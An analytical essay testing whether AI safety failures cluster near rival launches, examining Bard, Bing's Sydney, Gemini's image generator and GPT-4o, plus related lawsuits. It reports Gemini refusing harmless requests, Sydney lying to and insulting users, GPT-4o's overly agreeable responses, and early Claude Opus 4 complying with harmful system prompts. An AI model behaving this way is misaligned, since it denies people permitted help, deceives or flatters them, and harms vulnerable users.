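# Testing whether AI safety failures cluster around competitive product launches

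## What the hypothesis claims and what a test of it needs

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the other companies that build the largest AI models release new versions several times a year, often within days of one another. Some of these releases have gone wrong in public. The usual examples are Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, chatbots from the same week of February 2023; Google's Gemini image generator in February 2024; and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with an April 2025 update that OpenAI soon withdrew. Critics suspect from the timing that companies ship products before they finish testing because a rival is about to launch or has just launched. The commercial-pressure hypothesis, a testable version of this suspicion, is that rivals' launches lead developers to cut safety work, so that failures occur more often near those launches.

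Many people who study AI risk believe some version of this hypothesis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers who respond to a competitor's announcement with quick releases of their own, often cutting short planned safety evaluations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, give the commercial reason: a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. OpenAI wrote in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that it worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Developers also have a reason to be careful. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, is that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public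 and regulators would turn against them.

These statements mostly concern pressure in general, which exists all year. The hypothesis is narrower and so easier to refute. For it to be true, pressure must rise when a particular rival launches a particular product, and that rise must lead to more failures.

### The causal chain

Written out, the claim has five stages:

rival launches, or is expected to → release date moves forward → testing time shrinks → a detectable flaw is missed → users meet it

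The fullest statement of the chain for a single product comes from a lawsuit. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o, and her mother sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), the complaint in that case, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a competing Gemini model on May 14. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year. The complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch to May 13, compressed safety testing into one week and overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida makes the same claim about the date in its own suit, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Both are allegations by parties trying to win a case. They are still useful here because they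 include each stage of the chain, so one can ask what evidence would establish each stage.

GPT-4o came out a day before Google's event, but it could still have been a response to that event, because a company can react to a launch it expects. A test must therefore look at the days both before and after a rival's launch. The real trigger is the company's belief that a rival will launch, and outsiders seldom know when the company formed that belief.

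Next, competitive pressure has to change the launch date. A launch close to a rival's may have been scheduled months earlier, and only the earlier plan can show whether the date changed. Even if it did, the company could drop a feature rather than cut testing time (the days available for safety evaluation between a near-final model and its release). A test of the hypothesis should therefore compare GPT-4o's one week of testing with the testing that OpenAI had planned for that model. The lawyers instead compared it with the more than six months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4, a different model. It is at least plausible that people will take such risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that lagging players in a laboratory game showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option.

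The fourth stage depends on the word "detectable", because lost testing time matters only if the extra weeks would have revealed a problem. The lawyers cite a person involved in testing GPT-4 who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in, which is good evidence that long testing can find problems that shorter testing misses. However, Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure. They describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did, so running those benchmarks for longer would not have revealed the problem.

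Finally, users have to encounter the same flaw that the rush let through. The details of the Carrier complaint fit this condition less neatly than its summary does. The lawyers say ChatGPT answered Alice Carrier's messages about suicide appropriately during 2024, including the months after the May launch, and that its replies got worse with later updates. They also blame features that OpenAI designed into GPT-4o, so both accounts may be true. Still, a flaw introduced by a 2025 update is hard to trace to a Google event in May 2024.

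Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), writing about much larger disasters in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each link in a causal chain needs its own argument and that evidence for one link does not carry over to the others. They also hold that competition does not always reduce safety, and that it often acts through factors such as evaluation and the timing of deployment, which a researcher has to establish case by case.

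Timing data cover only the two ends of the proposed causal chain, the rival's launch and the public failure, so they cannot be used to test the links between them. If launches and failures do occur together, something other than this chain may connect them. If they do not, developers may still be cutting their tests without a public failure following. The chain also weakens any signal, even when each link is strong. For illustration, if each of four links held 70% of the time, a rival's launch would produce a failure by this route in 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of cases.

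### What counts as a failure, and what counts as near

A *safety failure* is harmful, deceptive or badly wrong behaviour by a released AI system that its developer did not intend. This excludes flaws that a company catches before release. Whether the developer intended a behaviour can be disputed. The Carrier lawyers contend that GPT-4o performed exactly as OpenAI intended, while OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update over what it called "overly agreeable responses".

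A *safety regression* is a safety failure in a new version that an earlier version did not have, or that the developer had already fixed. Bard and Bing Chat were first releases, so their failures were not, strictly, regressions. A study that counts only regressions therefore excludes two of the best-known cases.

Developers use "regression" more loosely, for any worsening on a safety test. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that, on automated tests, the April 2025 preview broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash had, by 4.1 percentage points for text prompts and 9.6 for image prompts. For the later general release, the gaps were 8.7 and 12.9. Google marked these as regressions, but its reviewers read the flagged outputs and judged the overwhelming majority to be false alarms or not egregious. The company had also trained the model to follow instructions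 more closely and refuse less, which could explain the increases without a rushed launch. The OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents drawn from the news, records no actual harm. The model's scores therefore worsened, but there was no known failure. The chain above also leaves out the possibility that a developer sees worse scores and still releases the model, as Google did.

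Small drops of this kind are common. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on a test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), down from GPT-5.4's 99.8%. A researcher who counted every such drop as a failure would find failures at a great many launches, whether or not a rival launched a product around the same time.

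A *rival launch* is a competing developer's announcement or release of a comparable product. The *window* is the number of days before and after a rival launch within which another launch counts as near it. A *comparison launch* is one that the study counts whether or not anything went wrong. The study needs comparison launches to compute a failure rate.

### Other reasons to expect failures near launches

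Products fail for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals, and several of those reasons also put failures close to launch dates.

| Explanation | When failures should appear | More at launches near a rival's? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | At launches inside the window | Yes |
| Fixes that do not carry over to new training | At the launch of any newly trained model | No |
| New features that open new ways to fail | At launches that add features, and for some time after | Only if developers save features for contested launches |
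| More users and press attention | Soon after any launch | Only if two launches together draw closer scrutiny |
| Faults from routine updates | Between launches, on the developer's own schedule | No |

A developer trains safe behaviour into a model and has to make sure that the next model gets it too. This can fail through ordinary mistakes. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would often comply when the standing instructions for a session asked for harmful behaviour. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful instructions of this sort, though the company did not think this was the only cause. Anthropic said that restoring the data largely solved the problem (Fortune, 2025). Haste makes such mistakes more likely, but they can also happen without competition. In its 2026 system card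 for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed some regressions in how the models respond to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It left the fix in training for future releases and dealt with the regressions largely by changing the instructions that its own app gives the models, a kind of fix that does not carry over to the next model automatically.

New models do worse on safety tests than their predecessors often enough to matter, but not as a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke constraints less often in five families and more often in four, with the clearest rises in xAI's Grok (22.8 percentage points) and OpenAI's GPT (14.9). *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found mostly improvement. Alibaba's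 Qwen3.8-27B withstood 310 test combinations that had compromised its predecessor and did worse on only five. Between two versions of Claude Opus, 227 combinations changed for the better and seven for the worse.

A launch date alone cannot show why a model became less safe, since even careful studies of the models themselves have not settled the cause. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which tracks the security of AI-written code across model versions, leaves open why security is lost between versions, and notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 was easier to attack than its predecessor and that Gemma 4 recovered. Possible causes include the training data, the training recipe and the stronger model's own capability, but four generations are too few to tell a real dip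 from noise.

New features can cause failures that were impossible in the earlier version. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives the example of memory that persists between conversations, where an attacker can plant material that alters the chatbot's later behaviour, and stored private details can leak. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) makes a similar argument about voice and images, and adds that a single audit at release will not capture harms that develop with use. GPT-4o combined text, images and audio, and it also came out a day before Google's event. We would expect trouble at that launch whether the cause was new features or competitive pressure, so the date alone cannot separate the two explanations.

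Increased attention is the factor most likely to make a study's results misleading. A launch brings new users and reporters looking for faults, so faults come to light that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for months. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a product from the effect of when it was used. Across 14,420 conversations in four countries, the share of high-risk answers rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in Brazil from 6.2% to 34.6%. But the newer models also served the later conversations, and the study could not fully separate the two effects. This problem is worse around launches. When two companies launch in the same week, reviewers compare their products, and a fault in either is more likely to make the news. Failures would then appear to cluster near rival launches even if products failed no more often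 than before.

Routine updates alone should produce failures away from launches. The Carrier complaint lists updates to GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025, before the April update. Before looking at the results, researchers have to decide whether such an update counts as a launch.

A finding that failures cluster around a developer's *own* launches is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because carry-over problems, new features and public attention would produce the same pattern even in a market with one company. Supporting the hypothesis requires finding more failures at launches near a rival's than at other launches.

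A negative result would also have limits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes constant competitive pressure, under which each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. If that is right, competition damages safety equally at every launch, and a comparison of dates would not detect the damage.

### The two-by-two table

The comparison fits in four cells. Every launch in the study goes into exactly one of them.

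| | Safety failure | No safety failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Near a rival launch** | *a* | *b* |
| **Not near a rival launch** | *c* | *d* |

The failure rate near rival launches is *a*/(*a*+*b*), and the rate elsewhere is *c*/(*c*+*d*). The hypothesis predicts that the first is higher.

An invented example shows why all four numbers matter. Suppose developers make 100 launches, 80 of them near a rival's because the market is crowded, and 20 launches fail, 16 of them near a rival's. A critic could truthfully report that 80% of failures happened when a competitor was launching. But the failure rate is 20% both near rival launches (16 of 80) and elsewhere (4 of 20), so the rival made no difference. If only one of the other 20 launches had failed, the rates would be 20% and 5%. That would give the hypothesis some support, although the difference could also arise because launches near a rival's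 had more new features or more reporters watching.

The famous cases, as critics tell them, all belong in cell *a*. They became famous because they failed. Picking cases this way (selection on the outcome) excludes rushed launches at which nothing happened, so cell *b* is empty.

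## Bard and Bing Chat in February 2023

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot the next day. Within two weeks of the announcements, both companies were explaining embarrassing output from their products. The argument that these releases were rushed depends on the order of events, and some important events happened well before February.

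| Date | Google | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | | Microsoft starts testing a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India |
| Summer 2022 | | OpenAI shares its next language model with Microsoft |
| November 23, 2022 | | A user in India complains on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney's replies |
| November 30, 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Senior leaders declare a "code red" | |
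| February 6, 2023 | Google announces Bard | |
| February 7, 2023 | | Microsoft presents the new Bing and opens a limited preview |
| February 8, 2023 | Reuters points out an error in a Bard advertisement | |
| Mid-February 2023 | | Users publish hostile conversations with Bing, and Microsoft limits the length of chats |
| Mid-March 2023 | | OpenAI announces GPT-4, and Microsoft all but ends the wait for Bing |
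| March 21, 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain | |

### The telescope error

Bard made its most famous mistake in an advertisement that accompanied the February announcement. Its answer to a question about the James Webb Space Telescope included the false claim that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had taken such a picture in 2004 with a different telescope, in Chile. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error made the news.

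Bard's telescope error is decent evidence that someone rushed the advertisement, since a fact-checker could have caught it in minutes, but it doesn't show much about safety work. A chatbot could pass every test for dangerous advice and still get the history of astronomy wrong. The public also could not use Bard for another six weeks, so the error was a marketing mistake and does not meet the definition of a safety failure, which requires a released system.

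### What Google's staff warned about

The safety complaints about Bard came from inside Google, which opened the product in March. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is the main account, based on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before the opening, and one concluded that it was "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a note to an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

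The workers said Google decided to go ahead because of ChatGPT. Google had been wary of putting this technology into search before ChatGPT appeared, they said. In December 2022, senior leaders declared the code red and became willing to take more risk. They thought the public might forgive faults in products that Google called "experiments". Managers told safety and ethics staff not to obstruct the generative AI tools in development or try to stop them.

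The same month, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group that upholds Google's AI principles and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for the public. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai said that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. In March, members of her team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it.

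Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

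Most of Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and people who are unhappy with an employer are more likely to talk to a reporter. Gennai's statement is valuable because she had reason to defend the launch, yet she confirmed that reviewers had raised risks and that leaders above her then approved the release. Her remark about fairness is also useful because in it she compares two standards inside one company and gives speed as the reason for the lower one, which outsiders rarely get to see. Bloomberg does not report Bard's score, so it is unclear whether Bard needed the lower standard to be approved.

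The later stages of the causal chain are much less certain. The alarming comments concern a version that staff tried before Bard opened to the public, and Google says it strengthened the guardrails. Bloomberg does not describe any member of the public coming to harm by following Bard's advice. It also does not say how long Google would have tested Bard if ChatGPT had not existed, so nobody can calculate how much testing time was lost.

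Google's testers found flaws in Bard and wrote them down, but managers released it anyway. The case therefore also doesn't fit the usual hypothesis, in which hurried testers miss a flaw. Longer testing would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the launch had listened to the results, and it is hard to see why another month of the same findings would have changed the managers' minds.

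Some of this weakness predated ChatGPT. Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over the company's research on fairness. More than a dozen workers called that a turning point. One former employee said managers routinely discouraged work on fairness and even counted it against the employee in a performance review. Ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Google might therefore have released a chatbot with weak review even without a rival. But the workers describe a definite change in December 2022, and the earlier neglect does not explain its timing.

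ChatGPT came out 68 days before Google announced Bard and 111 days before Google opened it to the public. A study with a two-week window would miss the connection between ChatGPT and Bard. It would still correctly count Bard as near a rival launch, but only because Bing followed the announcement by a day and GPT-4 preceded the public opening by a week.

### A complaint from before ChatGPT

On February 7, Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to people who signed up, allowed everyone else a limited number of queries, and planned to reach millions of users in the following weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. During the preview, Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, professed love for him and told him that he was not happily married. Other users posted exchanges in which it insulted them or lied to them. Microsoft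 blamed long sessions, which it believed confused the underlying model, and limited users to five questions per chat and 50 per day.

Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to an older complaint on Microsoft's own support forum, dated November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had started the thread after trying a chatbot named Sydney on Bing. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, describes the exchange. Gupta compared Sydney to a robot called Sofia, and the chatbot's replies turned rude. When Gupta warned that the misbehaviour might be reported, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative, who did not seem to know what the product was, asked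 whether this was "a Bing issue".

Neither Mollman nor Futurism, which described a further exchange in the thread from December 5, could confirm that the transcripts are genuine. They probably are, because if the thread's date is right, a hoaxer would have had to invent Bing's peculiar manner more than two months before the public knew of it. Microsoft has also confirmed most of the background. A spokesperson said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had been testing in India since late 2020, and that the company had used the lessons in the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaint of this kind. He then conceded that his team seemed to have missed some reports, according to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems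 with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*.

The phrase "earlier models" leaves open whether Gupta was talking to the same system as Roose, but the evidence favors an early version of it. Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, according to people familiar with the project cited in Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*. OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft that summer, and Microsoft spent the following months combining it with Bing's search index and testing the result. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. A change of model would explain why a bot that had drawn little notice since 2020 became abusive in November 2022.

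If Sydney was already abusive on November 23, neither ChatGPT's release nor Bard's announcement can have created the fault. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT. Microsoft may therefore have known about ChatGPT before Gupta complained, and some of its employees worried that it would overshadow the new Bing. But OpenAI had handed over the new model in the summer, and Microsoft was already starting to build it into Bing when the notice came, so the notice seems a poor explanation for the model's behaviour.

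### Whether Microsoft rushed the release

There is fair evidence that Microsoft rushed out the new Bing, even though the product's faults were old. Warren's sources say that Microsoft had planned to announce it in late February and brought the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard. Most timing cases lack evidence of an earlier plan to compare with the actual date. However, Warren does not name the sources or say when Microsoft made the change. Since Google announced Bard only a day before the event, Microsoft was presumably acting on what it expected Google to do.

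OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine, according to Business Standard's summary of the Journal's reporting. If that is accurate, Microsoft, like Google, launched its product after somebody who knew it had advised caution. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different account. He wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms before release and had built new ways to measure and reduce them.

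Two more weeks probably would not have saved the launch. Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's forum for 76 days before the February event, and Parakhin said his team had missed reports like it. Microsoft had enough time but was not reading its feedback, or at least not the relevant part. But once the hostile conversations became news, the company capped the length of chats, less than two weeks after launch. If it had known about the problem in January, two weeks might well have been enough to make the same crude fix.

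Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, making a similar point: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The forum thread partly supports this defence, because a user found the fault. But the user found it during a limited test in India, so Microsoft did not need a worldwide launch to learn of it.

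Microsoft kept expanding access to the chatbot after the bad publicity. On February 22 it was bringing the chatbot to phones, according to Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023), and by mid-March almost anyone could use it without waiting. Microsoft already knew about the fault and had the caps in place, so these decisions look more like a deliberate risk than an oversight.

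The Bing failure is also hard to date, because the public learned of the fault almost three months after Gupta reported it. The February headlines would place the failure just after Bard, while the forum thread would place it before ChatGPT. This gap is an example of discovery lag, the time between a flaw entering a product and the public learning of it.

### The test in India

It is also unclear whether anyone had reviewed the model before the Indian trial. Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI established procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release, and that GPT-4 went through this process. Later reporting suggests that some people in India used GPT-4 before the review was complete.

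Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. By this account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India during 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. A Microsoft spokesperson at first denied that the test involved GPT-4, but the company confirmed it after the investigation appeared. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz draws on an earlier Wall Street Journal article and puts more of the blame on Altman, who he says allowed the test and did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. In both accounts, the test went ahead without the joint board's approval.

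Mowshowitz also says the model in that test was Sydney. This fits the dates and Warren's account of the bot's changed personality, although no one has shown that Gupta's conversation used GPT-4. If it did, Microsoft would have skipped a required review before either ChatGPT or Bard was on the market. That would make Bing's safety neglect more serious than critics usually claim, but harder to explain as a reaction to rivals.

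The India test came up in court in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the safety review. Schizer said it is "a big problem" if a chief executive withholds such information from the board. He was assessing how a nonprofit should behave if the facts were as Musk's side described them, so his answer does not establish what happened in India. The same article reports that Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified about a missing review of GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". This appears to merge two disputes, since Mowshowitz lists the Indian test of GPT-4 separately from a later argument over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's approval.

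Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk's side on the same day. She said OpenAI had moved away from research towards commercial products and eventually dissolved both of its long-term safety teams. About half of her team left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there. Piedmont Exedra reports that under cross-examination she acknowledged that commercial AI products needed large amounts of computing power, of the kind OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft, but added that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also said that xAI, Musk's AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

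Campbell told the jury that she signed the 2023 letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Her testimony is useful first-hand evidence that commercial priorities grew over several years, but such a gradual change cannot explain why one particular launch went wrong.

### One episode

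A careful study would count Bard and Bing Chat as a single competitive episode in the two-by-two table, rather than as two independent failures near a rival launch. Each was the rival launch that the other was near, so a study that puts one inside the window automatically includes the other. The companies were also reacting to each other. Microsoft reportedly moved its event because of Google, while Google was chasing OpenAI, whose model Microsoft was about to put into Bing. Both products drew the press's attention in the same week.

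Workers' accounts and Gennai's remarks are strong evidence that Google tolerated more risk because it was racing OpenAI. The evidence on Bing is mixed. Competition with Bard probably explains why Microsoft launched about two weeks early, but the hostile replies had an older cause, which neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has fully explained.

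## Gemini's image generator and GPT-4o

In February 2024, a year after announcing Bard, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini and gave it an image generator that could depict people. The generator went live around February 1. Before the end of the month, users were sharing historically absurd images, including racially diverse Nazis, and a selloff had cut about $90 billion from the market value of Google's parent company. Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22, and a senior vice president published an explanation the next day.

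### A fault in the tuning

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two technical causes. First, Google tuned the tool to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, but did not exclude requests for which variety made no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting or a white veterinarian. Second, the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

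Google introduced the fault in Gemini's image generator while preventing a different one, which probably made it easy to miss. Someone checking whether the tuning worked would have asked for football players, seen a diverse group and moved on, but asking for a medieval Viking would have revealed the problem within a minute. A few hours of testing with better-chosen requests would have helped more than another month with the old ones.

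Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, told a gathering in San Francisco that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He had no obvious reason to invent this, so it is fair evidence that Google missed a flaw it could have caught. But he did not explain why the testing fell short, and neither he nor Raghavan gave a deadline or competition as a cause.

The rival product closest in time is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI announced it on February 15, two weeks after Google's tool went live, so the announcement cannot have caused Google's launch. Google could still have been racing Sora if it had known about the product in January, but there is no evidence that it did. The announcement came a few days before the scandal, so a researcher who dated the failure by its headlines could easily mistake Sora for a trigger.

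Earlier products are better candidates. OpenAI added its image generator DALL-E 3 to the paid versions of ChatGPT in October 2023, giving ChatGPT an ability that Google's chatbot lacked. Midjourney, a popular image company, released a new version in December. Google may well have wanted to catch up with DALL-E 3, but it took more than three months to respond, and no insider has described a rush like the one Bloomberg's sources described for Bard. The Gemini case is a real safety failure but very weak evidence about competition.

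### GPT-4o and Google's conference

The case of GPT-4o is the reverse of that of Gemini's image generator. There is good evidence that a rival influenced the launch, but the connection between the launch and the later harm is doubtful.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on a livestream on May 13, 2024. Google's annual developer conference opened the next day, and Fortune (2024) had already told readers to expect AI news there. Google also tried to draw attention away from OpenAI by posting a video of its own voice assistant about half an hour before the livestream, Mann reported in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI by teasing its new AI*. Choosing a date to upstage a competitor is ordinary marketing, and it harms nobody if the product is ready.

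In July 2024, the Washington Post published an article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, on whether GPT-4o had been ready for release. OpenAI had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of tests meant to show whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

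A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". Expecting this, he had agreed a fallback plan in April with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. If the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the internal advisory group that it would have little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", admitted that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

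These accounts are reasonably consistent. The model arrived late, the launch date didn't move, and the tests had to be done in the time left. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favor, because a company that meant to launch whatever the tests showed would not have needed one. Many of the dismayed employees also expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that the company was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

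The Post did not name Google as the reason for the date, but *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) did in October 2024. Its sources, current and former employees and others who knew the company, said that Google's conference had largely dictated the deadline. OpenAI knew that Google would tease a model with similar abilities and wanted to draw attention away from it. One source said that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change.

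That last detail is useful because it lets us compare two decisions by the same executive. If the source is right, the usual way of getting more testing time had worked before but failed when Google's event was near. The article also came out almost eleven months before the first GPT-4o lawsuit to make similar claims, so lawyers cannot have shaped it. However, the source is anonymous, and OpenAI denied the account, saying that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a launch the day before Google's conference and with the preparedness team's description of its own schedule as squeezed.

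Kahn and colleagues also report the only specific flaw that OpenAI may have missed because of the short schedule. OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its tests by launch day, although the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. One source said a researcher found after the launch that the model seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's rules forbid releasing a model with a "high" score. The company replied that a faulty method had produced the higher readings and that "medium" was correct. The claim comes from one person and OpenAI disputes it, so it shows little more than that checking continued after the launch.

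GPT-4o's testing also lasted longer than one week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published that August, describes work with more than 100 outside testers, who tried successive versions from early March until late June. OpenAI ran the catastrophe tests throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. The week was therefore the last stage of testing, when the team could examine something close to the finished product. Outside testing continued for about six weeks after the launch. Part of that later work concerned the new voice mode, and OpenAI had held back some audio and video features for further safety work. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after the text version was out.

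### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Paragraphs 96 to 105 of the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) give a continuous account of GPT-4o's launch, but the support for the claims in it varies widely.

| Claim by the Raines' lawyers | Basis they give | Support from elsewhere |
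|---|---|---|
| Altman learned of Google's plans and moved the launch forward from later in the year | None | Kahn and colleagues' sources say that Google's event largely dictated the date, but do not mention a later plan |
| OpenAI compressed months of planned evaluation into one week | "According to reports" | The Post reported the week, but not the planned months |
| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | None | Kahn and colleagues' source says that staff asked Murati, who refused |
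| OpenAI planned the party before it knew the model was safe | An employee's words | The employee spoke to the Post |
| The preparedness team called the testing "squeezed" | The team's words | Its representative spoke to the Post |
| The rush produced contradictory rules on self-harm | The lawyers' reading of OpenAI's rules | None |

The first claim matters most for the commercial-pressure hypothesis and is also among the least supported. The date of Google's conference was public, so Altman very likely knew it. People dispute whether OpenAI had planned to wait until later in 2024, which a single internal schedule could settle.

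The lawyers also stretch some of their evidence. They write that William Saunders, a research engineer, revealed a pattern of rushed safety work "after the rushed launch". According to the Post's article, Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he can't have been describing its final tests. The lawyers say the launch triggered the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling far more advanced AI. Both left within days of the launch, but they had older reasons to go. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, and the lawyers themselves quote Leike's complaint that his team had been struggling to get computing power.

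Later plaintiffs mostly repeat this material. Tech Justice Law Project's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed for a man who alleges that ChatGPT damaged his mental health, copies the Raines' sentence about Altman accelerating the launch word for word. Tech Justice Law Project's Carrier complaint and its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) share the one-week claim, the claim that Altman personally overruled his staff and the quotation about the party, in nearly the same words. The four lawsuits present one set of allegations rather than four independent confirmations, and the best-supported parts come from one newspaper article.

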